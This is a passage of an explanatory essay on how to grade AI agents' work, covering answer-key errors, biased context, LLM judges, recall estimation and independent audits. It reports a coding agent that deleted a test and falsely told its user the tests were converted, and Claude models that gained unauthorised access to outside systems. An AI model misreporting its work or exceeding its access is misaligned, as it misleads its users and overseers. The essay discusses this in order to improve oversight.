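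Even specialists working on their own research topics make such mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished calculations with solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several of them wrong. The researchers consulted the physicists and found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50. After the final runs, an automated check also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible.

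A grader that used the original key would have marked Astra's correct answers wrong. A second physicist who worked through the problems properly would have found the key wrong, but a test that treated the key as the truth would have counted the physicist's judgement as an error.

Checking only the disagreements misses any mistake that Astra and a physicist shared. Such mistakes are possible because some of the physicists used AI tools to solve their own problems. A second expert should therefore solve the disputed cases and a random sample of the agreed ones, without seeing the key or the model's answer. If the experts still can't settle a case, labelling it uncertain, as Zhai and colleagues did, is better than guessing.

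### Context that misleads

More information can also lead an expert to the wrong verdict. After the Madrid train bombing, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to an innocent man. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this well-known mistake to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience.

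For each examiner, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in 2000. A colleague showed the examiner this pair, claimed that it was the FBI's mistaken match, and asked for a judgement based only on the prints. The examiners had agreed months earlier to be tested without notice, and they thought this was ordinary work. Three of them said that the prints did not match, and a fourth said there was too little information to decide. Only one still called the pair a match. Two other experienced examiners, who had not heard the story, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

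Five people is a very small sample, and there was no comparison group that re-examined old prints without hearing the story, so some of the five might have changed their minds anyway. In a second study, *Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006), examiners reversed earlier decisions on six pairs of prints in 48 trials. Only two of the six examiners were consistent throughout. Reversals were most common when the prints were difficult and when the examiner had heard about other evidence, such as a confession. The story about the FBI was probably an unusually strong influence, but weaker influences seem to matter too.

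The FBI's mistake had no bearing on whether the ridges in the two prints matched, but the airline's policy determines whether the agent should have cancelled the booking. A team deciding what to show its graders can therefore ask whether each piece of information could change the correct verdict. The booking date could change it, but the name of the model behind the agent and the previous reviewer's opinion could not.

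A model's reputation can nevertheless affect how people rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models to produce an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms. Beforehand, each person saw a page describing the model they would supposedly use, which could be the real one, a better one or a worse one.

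Before they started, people who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this difference but did not remove it. The model's real capability affected the quality of the work, but the description of the model had no measurable effect.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Morabito and colleagues found that people's ratings varied with whether the model had met their expectations, not with the quality of its work. But the participants themselves reported whether the model had met their expectations, so these reports naturally correlated with their ratings. The quality scores, which came from GPT-5, were also noisy. They correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, though the human raters agreed with one another no better. The random assignment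 of descriptions is firmer evidence, and it shows that a description can influence a lay user's general impression of a model. Such an impression is easier to sway than an expert's verdict on whether one action broke a policy.

The researchers recommend either hiding the model's identity from raters or measuring raters' expectations and adjusting for them in the analysis. Hiding the name works only if raters can't recognise the model from its style.

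### Recording a verdict before revealing the context

When graders need context, sequential disclosure provides it while tracking its influence. The grader first sees only the request and the output, and records a verdict, a level of confidence and a reason. "Cannot assess" is an acceptable verdict at this stage. The team locks that answer and then reveals the context one piece at a time. After each piece, the grader records whether the verdict has changed and, if so, which fact changed it. The team reveals information that could not affect the correct verdict, such as the model's name, last or not at all.

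A grader judging the cancelled booking might first answer "cannot assess", then fail the agent once she has the policy and the reservation record. If she cites the rule the agent broke, anyone can check that change. If she instead changed her verdict after learning that a cheap model ran the agent, and could point to no new fact about the booking, the team would have good reason to keep her first verdict.

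Having a grader judge the work first without the context and then with it shows how much the context changes that person's verdicts. This comparison is otherwise easy only with models. Forming a view first may also make the grader less likely to defer to the AI. In the skin-disease experiment, physicians deferred to the AI more often when they saw its answer before forming their own.

Some verdicts will change just because the grader has looked at the output twice. To allow for this, the team can give the grader the real context for half of the outputs and an irrelevant page for the other half. If 12 of 50 verdicts change with the real context and 3 of 50 with the irrelevant page, the context probably accounts for about nine of the 12 changes. Those changes still need checking, because misleading context would also change verdicts.

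Graders may also be reluctant to contradict a verdict they have just written down, in which case the procedure understates the effect of the context. Comparing their verdicts with those of a separate group that sees everything at once would show by how much. Since every grader reads each case at least twice, a team would probably use the procedure only on a sample of outputs.

### Preferences and errors

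An insider who has all the relevant facts and no misleading ones may still reject work that has nothing wrong with it. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged, so their rejections can't always mean the code was faulty.

A grader's objection passes a simple test if the grader names the rule that the work broke or the harm it would cause, and a second insider accepts the objection. The second insider should not know who raised it, or whether a person or an AI did the work. The table applies the test to three invented objections from airline staff.

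| Objection | Rule or consequence named | Second insider | Count it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancelled a ticket that met none of the four conditions | The cancellation policy | Agrees | An error |
| The agent explained the refund in one line | Customers will phone to ask for details | Doubts that they will | Unresolved |
| The reply should have opened with the customer's name | None | Would also have used the name | A preference |

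Both parts are necessary. Colleagues often share tastes, so leaving out the customer's name isn't an error just because a second insider agrees it should be there. Anyone can invent a consequence to justify a dislike, so someone else needs to judge whether that consequence is plausible. The airline could settle the second objection by comparing how many customers phone after short and long explanations.

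Two insiders can also read a named rule differently, as Im's annotators often did with the policies (their kappa was only about 0.3). When that happens, the objection stays unresolved until the organisation clarifies the rule.

The test also disadvantages experienced people who sense a problem before they can explain it. A maintainer may feel uneasy about a change because something similar caused a failure years ago. It makes sense to give her time to find the earlier case, and to count her objection as unresolved until she does. An organisation that still wants to enforce a preference can write it into the rubric and the agent's instructions, and hold the agent to it from then on.

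### What a faulty standard does to the measured gap

All of these problems affect the measured gap between informed and uninformed graders, but they don't all make it smaller. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are real failures, an informed grader has a recall of 0.85, an uninformed one has a recall of 0.35, and both have a specificity of 0.95. Their balanced accuracies are 0.90 and 0.65, so the true gap is 0.25.

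Now suppose that the expert who sets the standard makes random mistakes on a tenth of the outputs, passing 20 failures and failing 80 good outputs. Of the 260 outputs that the expert fails, 180 (69%) are real failures. Of the 740 that the expert passes, 720 (97%) are good. If these mistakes are unrelated to the graders' own,

measured gap = true gap × (share of the expert's fails that are right + share of the expert's passes that are right − 1)

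which is 0.25 × (0.692 + 0.973 − 1), or about 0.17. The expert is right 90% of the time, but the mistakes hide a third of the gap. Morabito and colleagues use similar reasoning about a program that classified users' messages without knowing which description each user had seen. They argue that its errors would blur the differences between the groups and not create them.

The formula applies to balanced accuracy. The measured gap in recall can grow even when the expert's mistakes are random. In Im's study, the policy raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall for wrong decisions by 32 points, but it also raised the share of fully correct conversations that Sol wrongly marked as failures by 53 points. If a fifth of the supposed failures had really been fully correct conversations, Sol's extra false alarms on them would have counted as correct detections, and the measured gain in recall would have been about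 36 points. In a small sample, random mistakes can also favour the informed grader by chance.

Systematic bias in the experts' judgements can create or reverse a gap between the scores of informed and uninformed graders. Suppose the experts correctly fail all 200 bad outputs but also fail 80 good ones because they dislike the style. An informed grader and an uninformed grader each catch 140 of the bad outputs. The informed grader shares the experts' taste and fails the same 80 good outputs, while the uninformed grader fails no good outputs. The uninformed grader is more accurate, but the informed one scores higher because it agrees with the experts more often.

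A shared blind spot has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with 30 failures, grader C had the reservation records and A did not. If the standard came from an expert who, like A, lacked the records and flagged only the ten obvious failures, at least 18 of C's correct flags would count as false alarms. The table gives balanced accuracy for the three cases.

| Problem with the standard | Informed grader: true / measured | Uninformed grader: true / measured | Informed grader's lead: true / measured |
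|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| A preference that the informed grader shares | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.14 |
| A blind spot that the uninformed grader shares | 0.95 / at most 0.85 | 0.65 / 0.95 | 0.30 / −0.10 or lower |

An error in an answer key can have any of these effects. If the error is unrelated to the graders' own mistakes, it usually narrows the gap. But if the informed grader sees the same key that is later used to score it, it can repeat the key's mistakes and get credit for them, which makes the key look more useful than it is.

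Misleading context causes a similar problem. If the experts and the informed grader have both been given the same false information, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the gap will look too large. If only the experts have been given it, an informed grader who reaches the right verdict will be marked wrong.

When experts grade work before its results are known, using their grades as the standard favours graders who make similar guesses. In the study by Si and colleagues, the first reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the reviewers who saw the results did. If the first reviewers' ratings were the standard, a grader who shared their enthusiasm would have scored well, and one who foresaw the disappointing experiments would have scored badly.

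A team can estimate the size of the problem by having fresh experts settle a random sample of cases, using the fullest evidence available. If the original standard's mistakes are unrelated to either grader's mistakes, dividing the measured gap by the multiplier in the formula gives a reasonable estimate of the true gap. If the standard's mistakes mostly match one grader's verdicts, that correction can make the estimate worse, and the team should rescore both graders on only the cases the fresh experts settled.

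## Who should grade the work of AI agents

Fresh experts with the fullest evidence cost too much to judge everything an agent does, so an organisation has to decide which questions need them and which a cheaper grader can answer. The choice depends mostly on where evidence of a failure would be.

### Where the evidence is

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of tests. The agent could not convert one test, so it deleted that test and told the user that the tests were converted. Someone who read only that message could not discover the deletion, but a short program that compares the lists of tests before and after the update would find it. Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

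*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. The table applies this idea to the airline's agent.

| Where the evidence is | Example of a failure | Simplest grader likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own text | The amounts in a refund message don't add up | A code check, or a context-free LLM judge |
| Source material | The customer's insurance doesn't cover her reason for cancelling | An LLM judge that has the policy |
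| The system's state | The agent says it cancelled a booking that is still active | A code check, or a judge that can query the system |
| A team's unwritten practice | The agent skips a question that experienced staff always ask | An insider |
| A later outcome | The customer disputes the refund a month later | A reviewer who returns to the case |

The choice of grader for the system's state depends on whether someone can specify the correct state in advance. If so, code is cheaper and gives the same answer every time. If not, the grader has to work out what to look up.

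Jarmak adds that each layer of checking should show the evidence needed for the next. If a code check reports only that a run failed, the employee who reads the run next has to find the fault again.

A team can estimate which graders it needs most by grouping its past failures according to where the evidence of each one was. But the team only knows about failures somebody noticed, so these groups will undercount those that only an insider or a later complaint could reveal.

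The kind of failure also matters when choosing among LLM judges. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of answers in which one answer had a planted flaw. On 245 pairs that at least one model had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 89.7%. But when the flaw was a missing qualification, it picked the better answer only 59.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 70.5% of the time. Agents often fail by leaving something out, such as not asking why the customer wants to cancel, so a team would do well to test candidate judges on its own agents' failures of that kind.

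### One cancellation from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells an airline's AI agent that she is ill and wants to cancel her trip. The agent opens her reservation, sees that she has travel insurance, and cancels the booking. It tells her that $640 will reach her card within a week and that her husband's ticket is not affected.

Code can settle much of this before anyone reads the conversation. It can check the reservation record to confirm that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, that the refund equals the fare, and that the booking is now cancelled. It can also check the three conditions for cancelling that don't involve insurance.

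If none of those three holds, the cancellation was allowed only if her insurance covers illness. An LLM judge can decide that from the policy, the record and the transcript. It should probably answer only this question instead of grading the whole conversation. When GPT-5 missed violations in Yang and colleagues' test, it had usually matched the agent's message to the wrong guideline, and a judge asked about one named rule doesn't have to find the right guideline itself.

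No prewritten check covers the statement about the husband's ticket, because nobody expected the agent to mention him. A judge that can query the reservation system finds his separate booking and confirms that the statement is true.

The run has now passed every check, but an experienced employee on the refunds desk fails it. She explains that the airline reclaims such refunds from the insurer, which rejects claims without a doctor's note, so staff always ask for the note before they cancel. Nobody had written this rule down. She names a consequence and a colleague confirms it, so the omission counts as an error rather than a preference. It would be unfair to blame the agent for breaking a rule it was never given, but the service still has a fault. If the airline adds the rule to the agent's instructions and the judge's questions, it will no longer need an insider to catch this failure.

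Two months later, a reviewer checks whether the insurer paid. If it paid even though the customer never sent a note, the refunds desk may be following a rule that the insurer has dropped. The airline needs to check only a sample of cases this way, but the sample should include runs that every earlier grader passed.

### Judges that inspect the system

The judge that looked up the husband's booking is itself an agent with its own tools. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) used such a judge on a large scale in *Continual Learning Exam*. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the agent maintains an old processor design. It must post test results in a Slack thread, open a pull request with several repairs, and write a notice for customers about known faults. The agent works in simulated versions of 19 applications, which keep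 the effects of its actions from one assignment to the next.

After each submission, the judge starts in a fresh workspace that the agent can't reach. It opens the submitted files and a snapshot of the applications, then looks for evidence on each item of a checklist. Checklists average 26.9 items, and the task's author specified the expected result for each item and the evidence needed to verify it. The submission passes only if it satisfies every item.

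A judge apparently doesn't have to be the strongest model available if it is told what to look for and can open the files. One judge ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and graded agents that ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a validation sample, its marks on individual items matched settled human labels 96.86% of the time.

Per-item accuracy is less informative about whole submissions. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every item, the judge would mark an entire checklist correctly only about 42% of the time (0.9686^26.9 ≈ 0.42). A perfect submission would then fail more often than it passed, because one wrong mark is enough to fail it.

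The results suggest this did not happen. The best agent passed 79% of the first assignments with a single submission, and the somewhat shorter checklists on those assignments probably explain only part of the difference. Either the judge's mistakes are concentrated in a few submissions, or many of them came from accepting items that the submissions did not meet. In the second case, the published pass rates would be too high, and the agreement figure alone isn't enough to rule that out.

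The figure also doesn't measure the judge's recall. If only 5% of the items in the sample were unmet, a judge could miss three in five of them and still agree with people on 97% of items.

The professionals had also done the hardest part of the grading in advance. The judge compared the work with answers that people had checked, so it did not have to solve the task or decide what mattered. This supports using such judges for requests that an organisation can describe beforehand, but it is weaker evidence about a live service where customers make unexpected requests.

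Zhang and colleagues propose a version that needs fewer resources for their food-ordering agent, but they have not tested it. The judge would call the same function that shows the agent the cart, then check that the cart matches the conversation. Any judge with this kind of access should be able to read the system but not change it. It should also see the system's state as it was when the run ended, because a later transaction could hide a mistake or look like one.

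### Getting insiders' knowledge into the grading

Much of what an insider knows can go into a rubric, but who writes the rubric, and when, affects what it covers. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, as well as five language models, to write criteria for judging a model's answers. Each person and model wrote criteria twice, once from the request alone and once after seeing an answer.

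The experts' criteria were mostly about facts, preventing misconceptions and what the reader would learn in the long run. Lay users cared more about whether the answer was easy to use and well presented. The models wrote low-level checks of whether the answer followed the request.

After seeing an answer, experts, lay users and models all wrote criteria about features it contained, so their lists became more alike. The experts also added criteria in response to errors, and the lay users in response to gaps, but the models did neither. A model that writes its rubric after reading a faulty answer may therefore include criteria that reward the fault.

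The researchers suggest using each group at a different stage. Experts would contribute before seeing any answers, since they wrote many of their most useful criteria from the request alone. This is sensible, but the study was qualitative and did not measure whose criteria catch more failures. Its experts also knew their field but not a particular organisation. An airline would need to ask its own staff, and it may be better to ask them after they have seen some answers, because people often recall an unwritten rule only when they see someone break it.

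A list of possible errors can help experts as well as models. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists graded a model's answers about their own papers. One question was about how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. A developer and the scientist both saw that the answer was incomplete, but only the scientist noticed that it got the order of the tests wrong.

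The researchers sorted such errors into 20 types and tried the list on ten more scientists. The scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers without the list, and seemed to notice more invented details and faulty citations once they had it. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers again. An insider could get the benefits of judging both with and without the list by recording a verdict before seeing it, as in sequential disclosure.

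Getting experts to do this work is hard. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher's 12 weeks inside a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were the university's teaching consultants. They got tired of repetitive tasks, and some struggled to write criteria because they knew little about how language models work. They also worried about what would happen to their knowledge once it was in the training data.

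The team adapted by generating extra examples when the experts had no time, writing the criteria with them, and sharing the scoring among experts, developers and an LLM judge. The experts stayed involved because they trusted the university, agreed with the project's purpose, and could shape a tool for their own community. A company can't count on any of these motives if its agent might replace the people it asks for help.

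This was one small team, but the lesson seems to apply more widely. Experts have little time, and routine marking uses it up fastest, so it makes sense to leave that marking to code and LLM judges and give experts the cases that only they can decide. An organisation should also tell experts whether it will use their verdicts to train a model.

### Reading what the judge passed

Many teams use an LLM judge as a filter and have people review only the runs it flags. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 200 fail.

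| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Good runs | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The judge flagged 60 runs, 50 of which are real failures, but it missed another 150 failures that nobody will see. Insiders who read the flagged runs may well conclude that the judge is excellent, because five out of six of its flags are correct.

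If the insiders also read 100 runs drawn at random from the 940 passes, they will find about 16 failures. Scaling up gives 0.16 × 940 ≈ 150 failures among all the passes, so the judge's recall is about 50 / (50 + 150) = 0.25. This estimate is rough because 16 failures in a sample of 100 are consistent with about 95 to 230 failures among all the passes, which puts the recall between 0.18 and 0.34. Even at the top of that range, the judge misses most failures.

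Reviewers find more failures per hour in the runs the judge flagged, so a team that wants to repair individual cases should read those first. Reading a random sample of the runs the judge passed shows how much it misses and reveals new kinds of failure. Reviewers should get both sets mixed together, without the judge's verdicts, so that they read the passed runs as critically as the flagged ones.

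Random sampling works poorly when failures are rare. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 items would contain about two defects. A judge that misses one of them would appear to have a recall of 50%, and one that catches both would appear perfect.

One remedy is to read a larger share of the runs where a failure is likely or would be serious, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the agent changed a booking in 140 of the 940 passed runs and only answered questions in the other 800. The insiders read 70 of the booking runs and find 35 failures, then read 30 of the others and find 3. The estimate is 35 × (140 / 70) + 3 × (800 / 30) = 70 + 80 = 150 failures. Without the weights, 38 failures in 100 runs would give an estimate of 357.

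Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what a filter can miss. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

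Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the scan. A random sample of practical size would probably contain no failures this rare, so a better test would be to plant invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds, as long as the people who design the scan don't also write the incidents.

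### Estimating the true failure rate

Once the airline has measured its judge, it can estimate the failure rate in later batches without reading so many runs. The method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It takes the earlier formula for the failure rate that a judge reports and solves it for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

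In the example, the judge flagged 6% of runs. Its recall was 0.25 and its specificity was 790 / 800 = 0.9875. The corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.9875 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.9875 − 1) = 0.0475 / 0.2375 = 0.20, which is the true rate.

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to show how far a judge like theirs could understate the problem. If the judge flags 10% of conversations, with a recall of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47%. This estimate depends heavily on specificity, because when recall is low, even a few false alarms make up a large share of the flags. At a specificity of 0.95, the same 10% implies a true rate of only 33%. They present these figures as illustrations because they had not measured specificity, and their recall was for recurring problems rather than individual conversations.

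The correction does not work when the judge flags nothing. The numerator is then specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's recall. The release gate for the food-ordering agent flagged nothing, although an analyst had found defects.

If a judge's recall is known, a run of results in which it flags nothing gives some information about the true failure rate. For example, if a judge has a recall of 0.2 and more than 15% of runs are failing, it will flag none of 100 runs less than one time in twenty. If it does flag none, a very high failure rate is unlikely, but a serious one is still possible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing provides no information about the true rate. This is right for their gate, which was not set up to flag such defects at all, but it is too strong as a general rule.

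The airline also has to measure recall again whenever the agent changes, because judges tend to accept a larger share of stronger agents' failures. If the airline corrects a new version's results with the old recall, the new version can look better than it is, so each version needs its own random sample of passed runs.

### Access and interest

The people who know most about an agent's work often have a stake in how it is judged. The team that built the airline's agent wants it to pass. Staff on the refunds desk may fear for their jobs and reject work they would accept from a colleague. Outsiders have less reason to favour either verdict, but they see only what the organisation shows them.

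In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. They had read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reasoned just as carefully and still rated the monitoring too highly.

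The reviewers worked only from that internal report, so they too depended on what Anthropic chose to write down. Anthropic could also redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Because the two reviews covered different questions, we can't tell from them how much the extra access changed METR's view. The November terms were clearer for readers because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

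SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't check Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something, but weaker reasons to doubt the finding about monitoring, which was unfavourable to the company. However, the public sees only published reviews, and a veto could have blocked a harsher one.

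In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Adding independent graders would not solve this problem if they too published only their conclusions.

For ordinary agent work, an organisation can use insiders' knowledge without giving them the final decision. Insiders say which rule or fact makes a run a failure and where to find it, while someone with no stake in the result draws the sample and settles disputes. It also helps to mix in cases that human staff handled, as METR did with human patches when it tested coding agents. This prevents reviewers from being stricter with the agent if they can't tell who did the work, and if they can, comparing their failure rates for agent and human work with an outsider's may reveal the bias.

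This arrangement protects least against insiders who keep quiet, because an outsider can check an objection but not a rule that nobody mentions. The organisation therefore needs insiders with different interests, such as one from the team that built the agent and one from the desk whose work the agent takes over.

### What a published grade should state

Readers of a published success rate usually can't inspect the runs, so they need to know how many failures the graders could have caught. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 lists the public evidence it used separately from the non-public evidence Anthropic shared. An organisation can report the evidence behind an agent's grades in the same way. The table shows what the airline might publish about its 1,000 runs. Details missing from the example are invented.

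| What to state | What the airline might publish |
|---|---|
| Who graded | One named LLM judge graded all 1,000 runs. Two refunds staff, one of whom had helped to build the agent, read 160. |
| What they saw | The judge saw the transcript and the policy. The staff also saw the reservation records, but neither the judge's verdicts nor any later complaints. |
| Recall on known failures | The judge flagged 18 of 40 failures from earlier months (45%). Judging by a random sample of passed runs, it caught about 25% of this month's (range 18% to 34%). |
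| How disputes were settled | The two staff disagreed on 12 runs. An auditor settled nine from the policy and the records. Three remain unresolved, and the airline left them out of the failure rate. |
| Result | The judge flagged 6% of runs. The estimated failure rate is 20% (range 15% to 28%). |

The gap between the two recall figures is likely to be common. Somebody had to notice the earlier failures before the airline could use them as a test, so they are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody has found. Publishing only the 45% would make the judge look better than it is. Recall on known failures is still worth reporting, because a team can easily repeat the test whenever it changes the judge, and a sudden drop is a warning. The airline should also state which version of the agent it tested, since the figures may not hold for the next one.
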